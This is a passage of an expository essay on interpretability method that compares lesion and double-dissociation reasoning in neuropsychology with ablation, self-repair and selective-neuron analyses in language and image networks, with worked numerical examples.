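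A double dissociation can still be useful evidence if Bullinaria is right. Patient KT read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words, while patient WB read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Damage to a reading network with a single route from spelling to sound can reproduce KT's pattern but, in Bullinaria's simulations, not WB's, so the two patients together are evidence against that kind of network. As an exception to his rule, he also found that damage spread across the whole network can produce a strong double dissociation without any modules if the irregular items are much more common in training than the regular ones.

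Bullinaria thinks his disagreement with Plaut is mostly about the word "module". The two lesion sites in Plaut's network contribute differently to concrete and abstract words, so one could call them modules, though Bullinaria would prefer to drop the term. He is right that the simulations don't conflict, but the disagreement still matters for researchers who have only patient data, because they would look for a component that handles abstract words, and the network has none.

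Neuropsychologists had recognised some of these problems themselves. In a 1988 book, Tim Shallice, Plaut's co-author on the reading network, listed several non-modular systems that could produce double dissociations. He also warned about cases in which two tasks draw on the same resource in different ways. For example, a mildly damaged patient might score 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while a severely damaged one scores 20% and 40%. Each patient is better at a different task, but damage to that one resource explains both results. A sign of such a case is that the first patient outperforms the second on both tasks. PW and CAV don't show this pattern, because each outperforms the other on one kind of word.

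A broader defence is that a double dissociation is ordinary evidence that supports whichever theory explains it best, and that the method never depended on a special rule for inferring modules. Chater, a critic who worked with Bullinaria on the early simulations, comes close to the same view. He denies that double dissociation is, as a general principle, a reliable guide to cognitive structure, and wants researchers to judge each case on its merits together with other evidence. This is the most reasonable position, but it gives up the method's appeal, which was that two patients seemed to be enough to infer separate modules.

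### How the rest of the brain reacts

All of these networks were simulations, and Crusio complained that neuropsychologists made little use of evidence from real nervous systems, which he thought strongly supported Farah. The hippocampus looks like a distinct module under the microscope, but it exchanges signals with the entorhinal cortex and each affects the state of the other, so we can't assume that one would work normally after damage to the other. Crusio also cites experiments in which lesions to the septum had widely different effects on behaviour in different inbred strains of mice. A lesion's effect therefore depends on the rest of the brain as well as on the part removed.

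Experiments on zebra finches show how much the timing of a lesion can matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Otchy and colleagues (2015) on a brain region involved in song. Briefly silencing the region disrupted singing at once, whereas destroying it caused a deficit from which the birds recovered. A researcher who only silenced the region would probably conclude that it is essential for song, while one who tested the birds only after they had recovered would probably conclude that it is unnecessary.

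Hu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect doesn't cleanly measure what the region does. They support this by citing Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), who examined the practice of inferring what brain structures do from the effects of lesions. Recovery doesn't prove that the region normally does nothing for song. Other circuits may have returned to normal after an initial shock, or they may have taken over the region's work. In either case, the locality assumption failed because the rest of the brain changed.

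Recovery can also create a dissociation. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that reads single words and then retrained it. They wanted to reproduce surface dyslexia, KT's disorder, in which patients have particular trouble reading rare irregular words. The network showed this pattern only weakly right after the damage, but retraining turned it into a strong dissociation. If patients' brains relearn in a similar way, a neuropsychologist who tests them months after a stroke may be measuring the effects of recovery as much as those of the lesion.

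A trained network with fixed weights can't relearn in this way, so researchers who ablate its parts avoid one difficulty. They still face the other, because the surviving parts receive different inputs and can respond immediately, as in self-repair in language models.

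## Removing parts of a language model

Attention heads and MLPs are easy to ablate because they affect later layers only through the vectors they add to the residual stream. A researcher runs the model until a head has computed its vector, substitutes another vector, and runs the remaining layers. The researcher then compares the logits (the model's scores for every possible next token) with those from an intact run.

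### What to put in the gap

Zero, mean and resample ablation can change an attention head's output by very different amounts. Suppose one coordinate of the output is 7 for plural subjects and 5 for singular ones, and the two are equally common. On a plural sentence, zero ablation lowers the coordinate by 7 and mean ablation lowers it by 1. Resample ablation, which substitutes the head's output on another input, lowers it by 2 if that input has a singular subject and doesn't change it if the subject is plural.

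Only the difference between 5 and 7 carries information about the subject. Mean ablation removes this difference and keeps the constant part. Zero ablation also removes the constant part, which later layers may depend on, just as component B depended on A's constant output of 6. Resample ablation inserts a value that the head produces on another input, but it can be the value for the wrong kind of subject. A model might work without the signal but fail when given a false one. The researcher also has to average over many other inputs, because any one of them may happen to produce the same value as the original.

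### Parts that can stand in for each other

Even with a sensible substitute, removing one part at a time can give the wrong answer. Take a network with two parts, a and b, that are both on. In one version the output is 1 if a or b is on, and in the other it is 1 only if a and b are both on. Write Δ for the change in output after a removal. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

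interaction = Δ(a and b removed) − Δ(a removed) − Δ(b removed)

| | Output is "a or b" | Output is "a and b" |
|---|---|---|
| Δ when a is removed | 0 | −1 |
| Δ when b is removed | 0 | −1 |
| Δ when both are removed | −1 | −1 |
| Interaction | −1 − 0 − 0 = −1 | −1 + 1 + 1 = +1 |

If the parts added their contributions, the interaction would be zero. A negative interaction means removing both parts lowers the output by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Single ablations attribute none of the output to either part in the "or" network and all of it to each part in the "and" network.

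Testing pairs of parts can still miss a dependence. If the output is "a or b or c", removing any two parts changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero and only removing all three reveals the dependence. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs of heads in a model with 144 attention heads, but there are far too many larger groups to test them all.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found something like an "or" in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, studies how the model completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". The right answer is "Rebecca", the name that appears only once.

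They described a circuit, meaning a small set of components that together perform the task. Some heads detect that "Mark" appears twice. Others steer the "name mover" heads away from "Mark", and the name movers copy "Rebecca" to the output. A few "negative name movers" lower the score of the right name. Wang and his co-authors speculated that this helps the model hedge and so avoid very large errors. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) reports that the circuit on its own reaches 87% of the full model's performance.

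When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, other heads that don't normally copy the name on this task began to do so. The researchers called these heads backup name movers. If they had removed only one head at a time, they would have underestimated the name movers' importance and would probably have missed the backup heads.

"Backup" describes what a head does on one task in one version of the model, rather than a fixed type of head. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing removed. The backup heads also copied the name when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the name movers usually cancel it before the later heads can act on it. After Chhabra and colleagues trained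 GPT-2 small on the name task for three more passes through the data, one backup head had become an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found self-repair in a much larger language model, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, while trying to automate ablation studies. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways.

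A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held constant. Its total effect is the change in that logit when a researcher ablates the layer and lets everything after it respond. McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller.

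To find out why, they recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The other attention layers hardly changed, so what Farah called the locality assumption failed at attention layer 20 and roughly held at the rest.

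The late MLPs changed too. In the intact model many of them lower the score of the top answer, which the researchers call erasure, and they lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted the answer was gone. The following toy model shows how erasure and replacement can look the same in an ablation study. Let u be the input and let x normally equal u. The output is

y = x + f

Suppose one component outputs x, a later component outputs f, and y = x + f. Normally x is u, and removing the first component sets x to 0. If f = −x, the later component always cancels x, so y is always 0. If f is 0 when x is present and u when x is missing, the later component replaces x, so y is always u. Removing x doesn't change y in either network, even though x supplies all of y in the intact second network and contributes nothing in the first.

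On average across prompts, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the logit lost from removals in the middle layers. The pattern was most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit between direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variance. Almost all the compensation there came from MLPs erasing less, and very little came from attention heads doing more. The image of heads growing back therefore fits the earlier layers better than layer 23.

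Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units and so could train a network to compensate for missing parts. McGrath and colleagues rejected this explanation because their model was trained without dropout. Self-repair can therefore arise without dropout, although dropout might still have contributed to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which favors networks that can work without it.

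### Splitting the effect of a single head

Whole layers are large things to remove, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text of the kind found in training data. For a given head they defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and resample ablation reduces this direct effect to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.8 instead, the self-repair is −0.3, which means later components contributed 0.3 less to the logit without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage.

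They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model family they tested, but it was incomplete and very uneven. Self-repair could make up for most of a head's effect on one token and almost none of it on the next. Sometimes the model gave the correct token a higher score after the ablation than before. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation and identified two causes that account for part of it.

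One cause is layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. The step divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If the ablated head is in the last layer and nothing else can respond, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

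Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, which gives a self-repair of 0.29 even though no later component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda examined one head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The scaling factor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, setting the output to zero could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed during the test. They estimate that the change in the scaling factor offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, a different quantity, and they treat the figure as rough.

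The other cause of self-repair is the erasure McGrath and his co-authors saw in whole MLP layers. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, so the self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active one offset at least 10% of a particular head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

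They also speculate about why a model would behave this way. Each layer may improve a draft of the answer in the residual stream, so a later layer fixes whatever an earlier one has left undone. In support, they added heads' outputs back to those heads' own inputs and found that some heads then contributed less, as if the task were already complete. But they noticed informally that induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, don't seem to be subject to self-repair, so the idea probably applies only to some heads.

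Rushing and Nanda are not very pessimistic about ablation. They argue that a researcher looking for a circuit only needs to know whether a head matters, and that a few heads matter so much more than the rest that partial repair rarely hides them. This is reasonable for the most important heads, but self-repair varies between heads, so it could push a borderline head below the threshold while leaving a less important one above it.

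### Ablation as a dose

A deletion compares only two states of a component, present and absent. It can't show whether a later component switches on when a signal disappears or responds in proportion to the signal all the time. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the signal gradually. They argue that much of what looks like self-repair is a fixed opposition already present in the intact model, which an ablation merely releases.

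Four open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had to answer "True" or "False" to a series of statements. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail, so that one was true and the other false. In each model, replacing the activity of one or two "core" neurons with their activity on the partner statement removed between 53% and 57% of the model's total preference for the right answers.

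Let a be a core neuron's activity on a statement, a′ its activity on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to any value v then gives a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activity unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 sets the activity to its value on the partner statement. For example, if a neuron has activity 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, m is 4. The table shows the dose each kind of ablation would give this neuron.

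| What the researcher does | Value v | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean ablation, with a mean of 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling from a true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Resampling from a false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

In this example, zero ablation reverses and doubles the signal on the true statement instead of removing it. On the false statement, it doubles the signal in the correct direction. Mean ablation works well here but not for every pair. If the activities are 5 and 4.5, their midpoint is 4.75, and the same mean of 4 gives the first statement a dose of −3. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 under mean ablation in their experiments.

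They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer at different doses. Most of these components were single neurons, and the rest were individual directions in the output of a head or MLP. With the core neurons held at a given dose, they swapped the component's activity for its activity on the partner statement, and counted the resulting loss of preference for the right answer as its contribution E. Between the doses −1 and +1, the results fell close to a line:

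E(λ) = own + γλ

They call a component with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay. Suppose γ is −1 and "own" is 0. The component lowers the right answer's score by 1 in the intact model and has no effect at dose 0, so deleting the core signal makes it look more helpful by 1. If "own" is 1 instead, the component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 after the deletion. It then looks like a backup that the deletion activated, although it follows the same rule in both cases.

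Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line to three doses and tested it on doses of +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a component's range of response. A measure computed from the weights, without running the model, predicted fairly well which components would have the steepest slopes, but not the direction of the slope.

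Ahmad and his co-authors repeated the test on the name task in GPT-2 small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. One negative name mover had a slope of −0.89, while the backup heads among the seven had slopes from −0.02 to −0.13. Two other backup heads did not measurably respond. The last head's response was curved, but it became linear when the researchers also controlled the strong negative name mover.

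This is good evidence that many of these components do not switch on suddenly when the core signal disappears. But the test doses lay between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might also fit. The GPT-2 result is somewhat fragile, since two of the heads fail the test if the fit leaves out the intact run. The main experiments cover a single task, and the proportion of counterweights may be high because the components were selected for outputs that favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component with no response in the intact model could still activate under ablation, which would be genuine self-repair.

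Their account also allows for an effect of normalisation, which they found explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components they checked. However, their method swaps activity instead of deleting it, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

If they are right, the locality assumption fails here in the same way as in the living-things network, but a researcher could measure the slopes beforehand and predict which components will appear to compensate.

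### Comparing an ablation with a meaningless change of the same size

Besides triggering self-repair, an ablation can cause damage unrelated to what the component computed, because any large enough change at a sensitive place in the network would do harm. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this in MambaVision image classifiers, which combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Mamba blocks process their input in sequence and carry forward a running state.

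Replacing a block's output x with its mean adds the vector (mean − x) to the residual stream. For comparison, Kousar and Zia added the same numbers in a shuffled order. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to anything that the block computed. They used ten different shuffles per block and tested the models on 50,000 images. The content effect is the extra accuracy lost under the real ablation:

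content effect = accuracy after the shuffled change − accuracy after the real ablation

In the smallest MambaVision model, the most damaging ablation of a single block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but the shuffled change lowered it slightly more, by 1.29 points. In an ordinary study, that block would have been ranked the most important based on the ablation alone. Across all 12 blocks, the average content effect was close to zero, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 points.

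The test can detect an effect of content where one exists. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, the real and shuffled damage differed significantly in seven of 12 layers, and the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage. Single ablations also did more damage in DeiT-Small, averaging 2.10 points compared with 0.34 in the small MambaVision model. Relative to total damage, the content effect in that MambaVision model was about as large as in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier, and much smaller than in DeiT-Small. The result therefore shows that what ablation measures depends on the network, not that ablation generally measures fragility. Researchers can't tell from the ordinary procedure which kind of network they have.

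The shuffled change also has a weakness, because it can put large values where a network normally has small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it lowered performance by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore tried a variant that keeps each number in place but randomly flips some of the signs, and they reached the same conclusion about MambaVision.

Removing the six attention blocks one at a time produced losses that add up to 2.96 points, but removing all six together produced a loss of 20.58 points. The interaction is therefore −20.58 + 2.96 = −17.62 points. Shuffled changes to the same six blocks produced a loss of only 7.81 points, even when the researchers kept the changes aligned with one another, so most of the loss from removing all six came from losing what the blocks computed.

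A negative interaction isn't enough to show that two parts share a function and back each other up, because two changes in the same direction can do more than twice the damage of one. Nine of the 66 pairs of blocks had a significant negative interaction. Kousar and Zia tested the four strongest pairs with aligned shuffled changes, and in three of them these meaningless changes produced nearly the same interaction.

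These experiments used image models, and the amounts may differ in language models. Kousar and Zia propose the same comparison for automated circuit searches, which discard components when ablating them has little effect.

### What a single ablation can support

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head, replacing its output with another value, and the model stops answering correctly. If nobody has shown that the model has parts with separate functions, this result shows only that the rest of the network fails to produce the answer on these prompts with this replacement. It doesn't show that the head computes the answer, or even that the head's information matters, since a meaningless change of the same size might have done as much harm. The same limit applies to ablating a direction found by a probe. If the model still answers correctly without the head, the head may be irrelevant,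 but other components may instead have taken over its role or stopped counteracting it.

Ablation can support a stronger conclusion when researchers combine it with evidence about what the component does. For the name movers, the evidence includes more than lost accuracy, since these heads attend to the right name and write it to the output, and other heads begin doing the same when the name movers are gone. The core neurons in the true-or-false task are another good case. Researchers replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on a nearly identical statement, and the model's preference shifted towards the wrong answer. A general disruption would be unlikely to shift the preference so far in that direction in all four models.

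In the clearest case, a control experiment, Kousar and Zia gave a small language model made of Mamba layers sequences of 256 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. The model had no way to predict the first copy, but it could predict the second by copying from the first, and it got 19% of those tokens right. In a Mamba layer, the setting B controls what the layer writes into its running state, and C controls what it reads out. Both normally change with the input. When Kousar and Zia fixed either B or C at average values in all 24 layers, copying accuracy fell to zero, but the model's prediction error on the first copy stayed almost the same.

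This is evidence that the model needs input-dependent B and C to copy. The first copy provided a check for general damage, and Kousar and Zia changed every layer at once, so no untouched layer could do the same job. When they fixed a third setting, the step size, at its average value, copying also fell to zero, but the error on the first copy rose too, so that result is harder to interpret. The experiment identified a mechanism spread across the whole model and didn't locate copying in any particular layer. Kousar and Zia could also largely predict the result, because Mamba's designers had made these settings depend on the input so that the model could select and copy information.

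## Selective neurons in image networks

Researchers ablate part of a network to see how it behaves without that part, but they measure tuning curves with the network intact. Interpretability researchers borrowed tuning curves from visual neuroscience, along with the habit of naming neurons after the images that activate them most.

### From face cells to dog neurons

After Hubel and Wiesel found neurons that respond to edges, other researchers found neurons that respond mainly to faces. According to Hu and colleagues, neuroscientists first used such cells to explain how the brain represents objects, but later turned to populations of cells because many cells together can carry information that no single cell carries.

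A convolutional network slides small filters over an image and records how strongly each filter's pattern appears at each position. Each filter counts as one unit, and later layers combine the early patterns into larger ones. In a trained network, the first filters respond to edges and colour contrasts, much as neurons early in the visual pathway do, and some later units respond to whole objects. If a unit responds to dogs and little else, people may call it a "dog neuron" and assume that the network uses it to recognise dogs.

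This supposition combines two claims that need different evidence: that the network's own axes are special, so single units are the right place to look for a concept such as "dog", and that the network's output depends on this unit. A unit could detect dogs perfectly without later layers using it, and later layers could also rely on a direction that runs across hundreds of units, none of which looks like a dog detector.

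The name given to a neuron can be wrong, because people choose the test pictures and may leave out whatever the neuron responds to most. In Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Harvard researcher Binxu Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap". Wang and Carlos Ponce therefore used generative AI to produce test images guided by the neurons' responses.

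Tuning curves from networks can also differ from those of brains. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared published recordings from a late visual area with units in two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16. When an object turns, most neurons in that area respond best at one angle and less on either side. The network units typically had several separate peaks, so a single preferred angle describes them poorly.

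In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) looked for the properties to which a whole group of units is tuned. They built 28 artificial edge filters that differed in three known ways: the angle of the edges, their spacing, and which side was dark. Then they tried four standard methods for reducing the filters' activity to a few components. Independent component analysis recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis missed the angle, perhaps because its components must be at right angles to one another. Neither non-negative matrix factorisation, which Jonas and Kording had used on the microprocessor, nor the fourth method recovered any of the properties.

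Independent component analysis also found all seven properties that Dey and colleagues expected in each of the first two layers of InceptionV1, another image classifier. The expectations came from an earlier catalogue of the network's neurons, and the researchers judged the matches by eye, which they acknowledge invites confirmation bias. The artificial filters are a better test because the correct answer was known. They show that four reasonable methods can produce four different sets of axes for the same activity.

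### The same activity on rotated axes

Suppose a layer has two neurons, x and y. The first has an activity of 4 when an image contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for grass. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

u = (x − y)/√2

v = (x + y)/√2

| Image | x | y | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a carpet | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Dog on a lawn | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5.66 |
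| Empty lawn | 0 | 4 | −2.83 | 2.83 |
| Empty carpet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rotation leaves every distance between images unchanged. For example, the dog on the carpet and the empty lawn are √(4² + 4²) = 5.66 apart on the old axes and √(5.66² + 0²) = 5.66 apart on the new ones. Linear decoding also works as well as before. On the old axes, a decoder can detect a dog whenever x is greater than 2. Since x = (u + v)/√2, a decoder on the new axes can detect a dog whenever 0.71u + 0.71v is greater than 2, giving the same answer for every image.

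The tuning of the units does change. Neuron x is a dog neuron, but u responds identically to a dog on a lawn and an empty carpet, while v responds identically to a dog on a carpet and an empty lawn. Averaged over the backgrounds, a dog raises x by 4 and leaves y unchanged, but it raises u and v by 2.83 each, so one strong dog neuron has become two weaker ones.

A tuning curve therefore depends on the choice of axes, so naming a network's units is justified only if there is some reason to treat its own axes as special. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) addresses this by examining which changes to a layer's activity leave the network's final accuracy intact.

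As in an MLP, a nonlinear function prevents later weights from simply undoing a rotation. Suppose the function turns negative numbers into zero, and x and y receive inputs of 3 and −1. Without the rotation, the function outputs 3 and 0. If the rotation comes first, the inputs become 2.83 and 1.41. Both are positive, so the function leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0. The axes therefore affect the network's arithmetic, but this alone doesn't guarantee that training will align the network's responses to dogs or grass with them.

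### Rotating a trained network

David Bau and colleagues tested whether training does so in *Network Dissection* (2017). Their method compares the parts of an image where a unit is most active with the parts people have labelled with a concept. The score is the area of their overlap divided by the total area they cover. If a unit is active over 100 pixels, a dog covers 200, and 60 pixels belong to both, the score is 60/240 = 0.25. A unit counts as interpretable if its score for some concept is high enough.

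Bau and colleagues tested two explanations for interpretable units. One is that concepts lie along most directions in the space of activity, so a random direction would look as meaningful as a unit. The other is that such alignments are rare and training finds a special set of axes. The researchers took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, gradually rotated the layer's axes at random, and counted how many different concepts the resulting units matched. The count should stay the same if the first explanation is right and fall if the second is.

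The rotated units matched fewer concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, repeated the full rotation on two AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of scenes and the other on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Interpretability fell significantly in both. It also counts the interpretable units in each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, from 57 of 96 in the first to 194 of 256 in the last.

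This is good evidence that AlexNet has a privileged basis in its last convolutional layer, but the result does not hold for every network. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) applied the same kind of test to two later designs, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50. In ConvNeXt and inside the residual blocks of ResNet-50, the percentage of interpretable units tended to rise as the axes rotated away from the network's own, which the paper calls surprising.

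Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts, while the later paper reports the share of units that match any concept. Suppose 200 units match 200 different concepts before a rotation, and afterwards 220 units all match "sky". The share of interpretable units has gone up, but the number of concepts has fallen to one. The difference in counting might not explain the whole disagreement. The networks also differ in design, so a rotation test on AlexNet is weak evidence about the axes of another network.

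*IRIS* (2026) studies orientation tuning in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Neuroscientists define orientation tuning for single neurons, but it is unclear what should count as a neuron in a transformer. *IRIS* therefore measures the tuning in three bases: the raw coordinates of the residual stream, the neurons of the MLPs, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. It treats the raw coordinates as a baseline and uses the MLP neurons to follow individual units through training.

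### Axes that brains and networks share

Network Dissection can detect only concepts that somebody has labelled. Another way to test whether axes are special is to check whether the same axes appear in systems that developed separately. Meenakshi Khosla and her co-workers devised a method for this, and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. For each unit in system B, the researcher finds the unit in system A whose responses correlate with it most strongly. The researcher then measures each pair's correlation on new stimuli, averages the results, and repeats the procedure after rotating the axes of A.

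Suppose system A is the two-neuron layer above, and system B also has a dog neuron and a grass neuron. On the original axes, each neuron in B correlates perfectly with a neuron in A, so the score is 1. After the 45-degree rotation of A's axes, the highest correlation between each neuron in B and any neuron in A is 0.71. If A's axes were arbitrary, a rotation would not change the score on average.

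*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that axes agreed across people, across artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. De Varda and colleagues, citing the full paper that Khosla's group published in 2026, say the finding covers sensory cortex and networks for vision and hearing. In these systems, the native axes come much closer to the best possible rotation than they do in language models, where rotation tests have found a small effect.

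This is stronger evidence for special axes than Network Dissection provides, because it needs no list of concepts and holds across such different systems. But as de Varda and colleagues point out, recurring in many systems doesn't make an axis interpretable. An axis could appear in every network without matching anything people have a word for. Also, when the brain data come from a scanner, a "unit" is a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons, so agreement between people shows that the blocks have similar tuning, but not whether the single neurons inside them do.

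Researchers have proposed several reasons why axes would recur. Khosla and colleagues found that the privileged axes keep fewer neurons active, require less wiring to later stages, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the demands of a hard task are enough to produce them, because a hard task has few good solutions and systems that master it therefore end up alike, even at the level of single units.

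Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether privileged axes help performance. They trained 180 networks to classify small photographs. In half of the comparison, training pushed the networks towards the axes of a reference network, and in the other half it pushed them away. The networks pushed towards the axes classified more accurately at every layer, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

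Srivastava and colleagues measured alignment with a score that reflects the whole population's activity as well as the tuning of single units, which makes the experiment less decisive. Networks trained to lower this score may have lost accuracy because they had to avoid a good overall representation, regardless of its axes. A cleaner comparison would be to train networks towards a rotated copy of the reference, which has the same distances between images but different axes.

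Shared axes also don't make a face unit in a network equivalent to a face area in a brain. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, applied the standard test for finding category-selective brain areas to 35 image models. They found category-selective units in all the trained models but in none of the untrained ones. They then compared these units with nine category-selective brain regions in eight people, using 515 images.

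| Median correlation with a person's brain region | Overall response | Pattern of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's region | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Category-selective units in a model | 0.56 | 0.21 |

In every region, no model agreed with a person's brain as well as two people's brains agree with each other. The fusiform face area, for instance, responds about equally to human and animal faces, and a region selective for scenes responds less when a scene contains people. The models' units reproduced neither pattern. These results are compatible with those of Khosla and colleagues, who tested whether a network's own axes agree with a brain better than rotated ones do. Dipani and Ratan Murty instead tested whether the agreement is as good as that between two brains.

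### Whether a selective unit matters

None of this evidence about axes shows that a network relies on its selective units. A simple measure of a unit's selectivity compares its average response to its preferred class with its average response to the other classes:

selectivity = (preferred − others) / (preferred + others)

Suppose unit A has an average activity of 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else, so its selectivity is 0.8. Unit B averages 6 for dogs and 4 for everything else, so its selectivity is 0.2. The network's score for "dog" is a weighted sum in which A has a weight of 0.1 and B a weight of 2. A adds 0.1 × (9 − 1) = 0.8 to the average difference in score between dog images and other images, while B adds 2 × (6 − 4) = 4. B contributes five times as much to the difference even though it is less selective. Selectivity doesn't take into account the weights that determine how later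 layers use a unit's responses.

Trained networks show this kind of mismatch. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) went further and changed how selective the units were during training. Lindsay, who reviews these and several other studies, adds that strong selectivity can even go with worse performance.

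Comparing the units of a trained network shows whether it depends more on its selective units than on the others. Changing selectivity during training shows whether a network needs selective units to learn the task, since it has time to find another solution. A network that could learn the task without dog neurons might still use the ones it has.

Some networks do use their selective neurons. In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), Bau and colleagues found units that matched nameable concepts and whose removal had the expected effect on the network's behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite this as a reason not to dismiss single neurons, and they treat the choice between neurons and populations as a hypothesis to test in each case. Bau's result is compatible with the one from Morcos's group, because selectivity can be a poor guide to a unit's importance across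 thousands of units even if particular selective units matter a great deal.

Neuroscientists also have mixed evidence on whether selective neurons matter. Stimulating or inactivating face-selective areas changed how animals and people perceived faces, so those neurons are involved in face perception. In the prefrontal cortex, however, researchers could still decode task details from the population after excluding all the individually selective neurons, which were the easiest to notice.

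Dipani and Ratan Murty report from lesion tests that the category-selective units in their models were neither necessary nor sufficient to predict the responses of category-selective brain regions. Because the tests measured how well a model predicts brain responses, they don't show whether the model itself needs its face units to recognise faces.

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle tested how lesioning selective units affects recognition. They trained models on natural images without category labels, using a method that teaches a network to tell individual images apart. Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words still emerged. Lesioning the units selective for one category caused selective recognition deficits, which differed between categories. This is fairly strong evidence that the groups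 of units have distinct functions, because a general disturbance of the network would not produce different deficits for different groups.

However, Prince and colleagues removed whole groups of units. Their result supports the claim that a network uses its face-selective units together. A researcher who wants to call one of them "the face neuron" would still have to remove that unit alone and show what happens.

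## Whether the axes of a language model carry meaning

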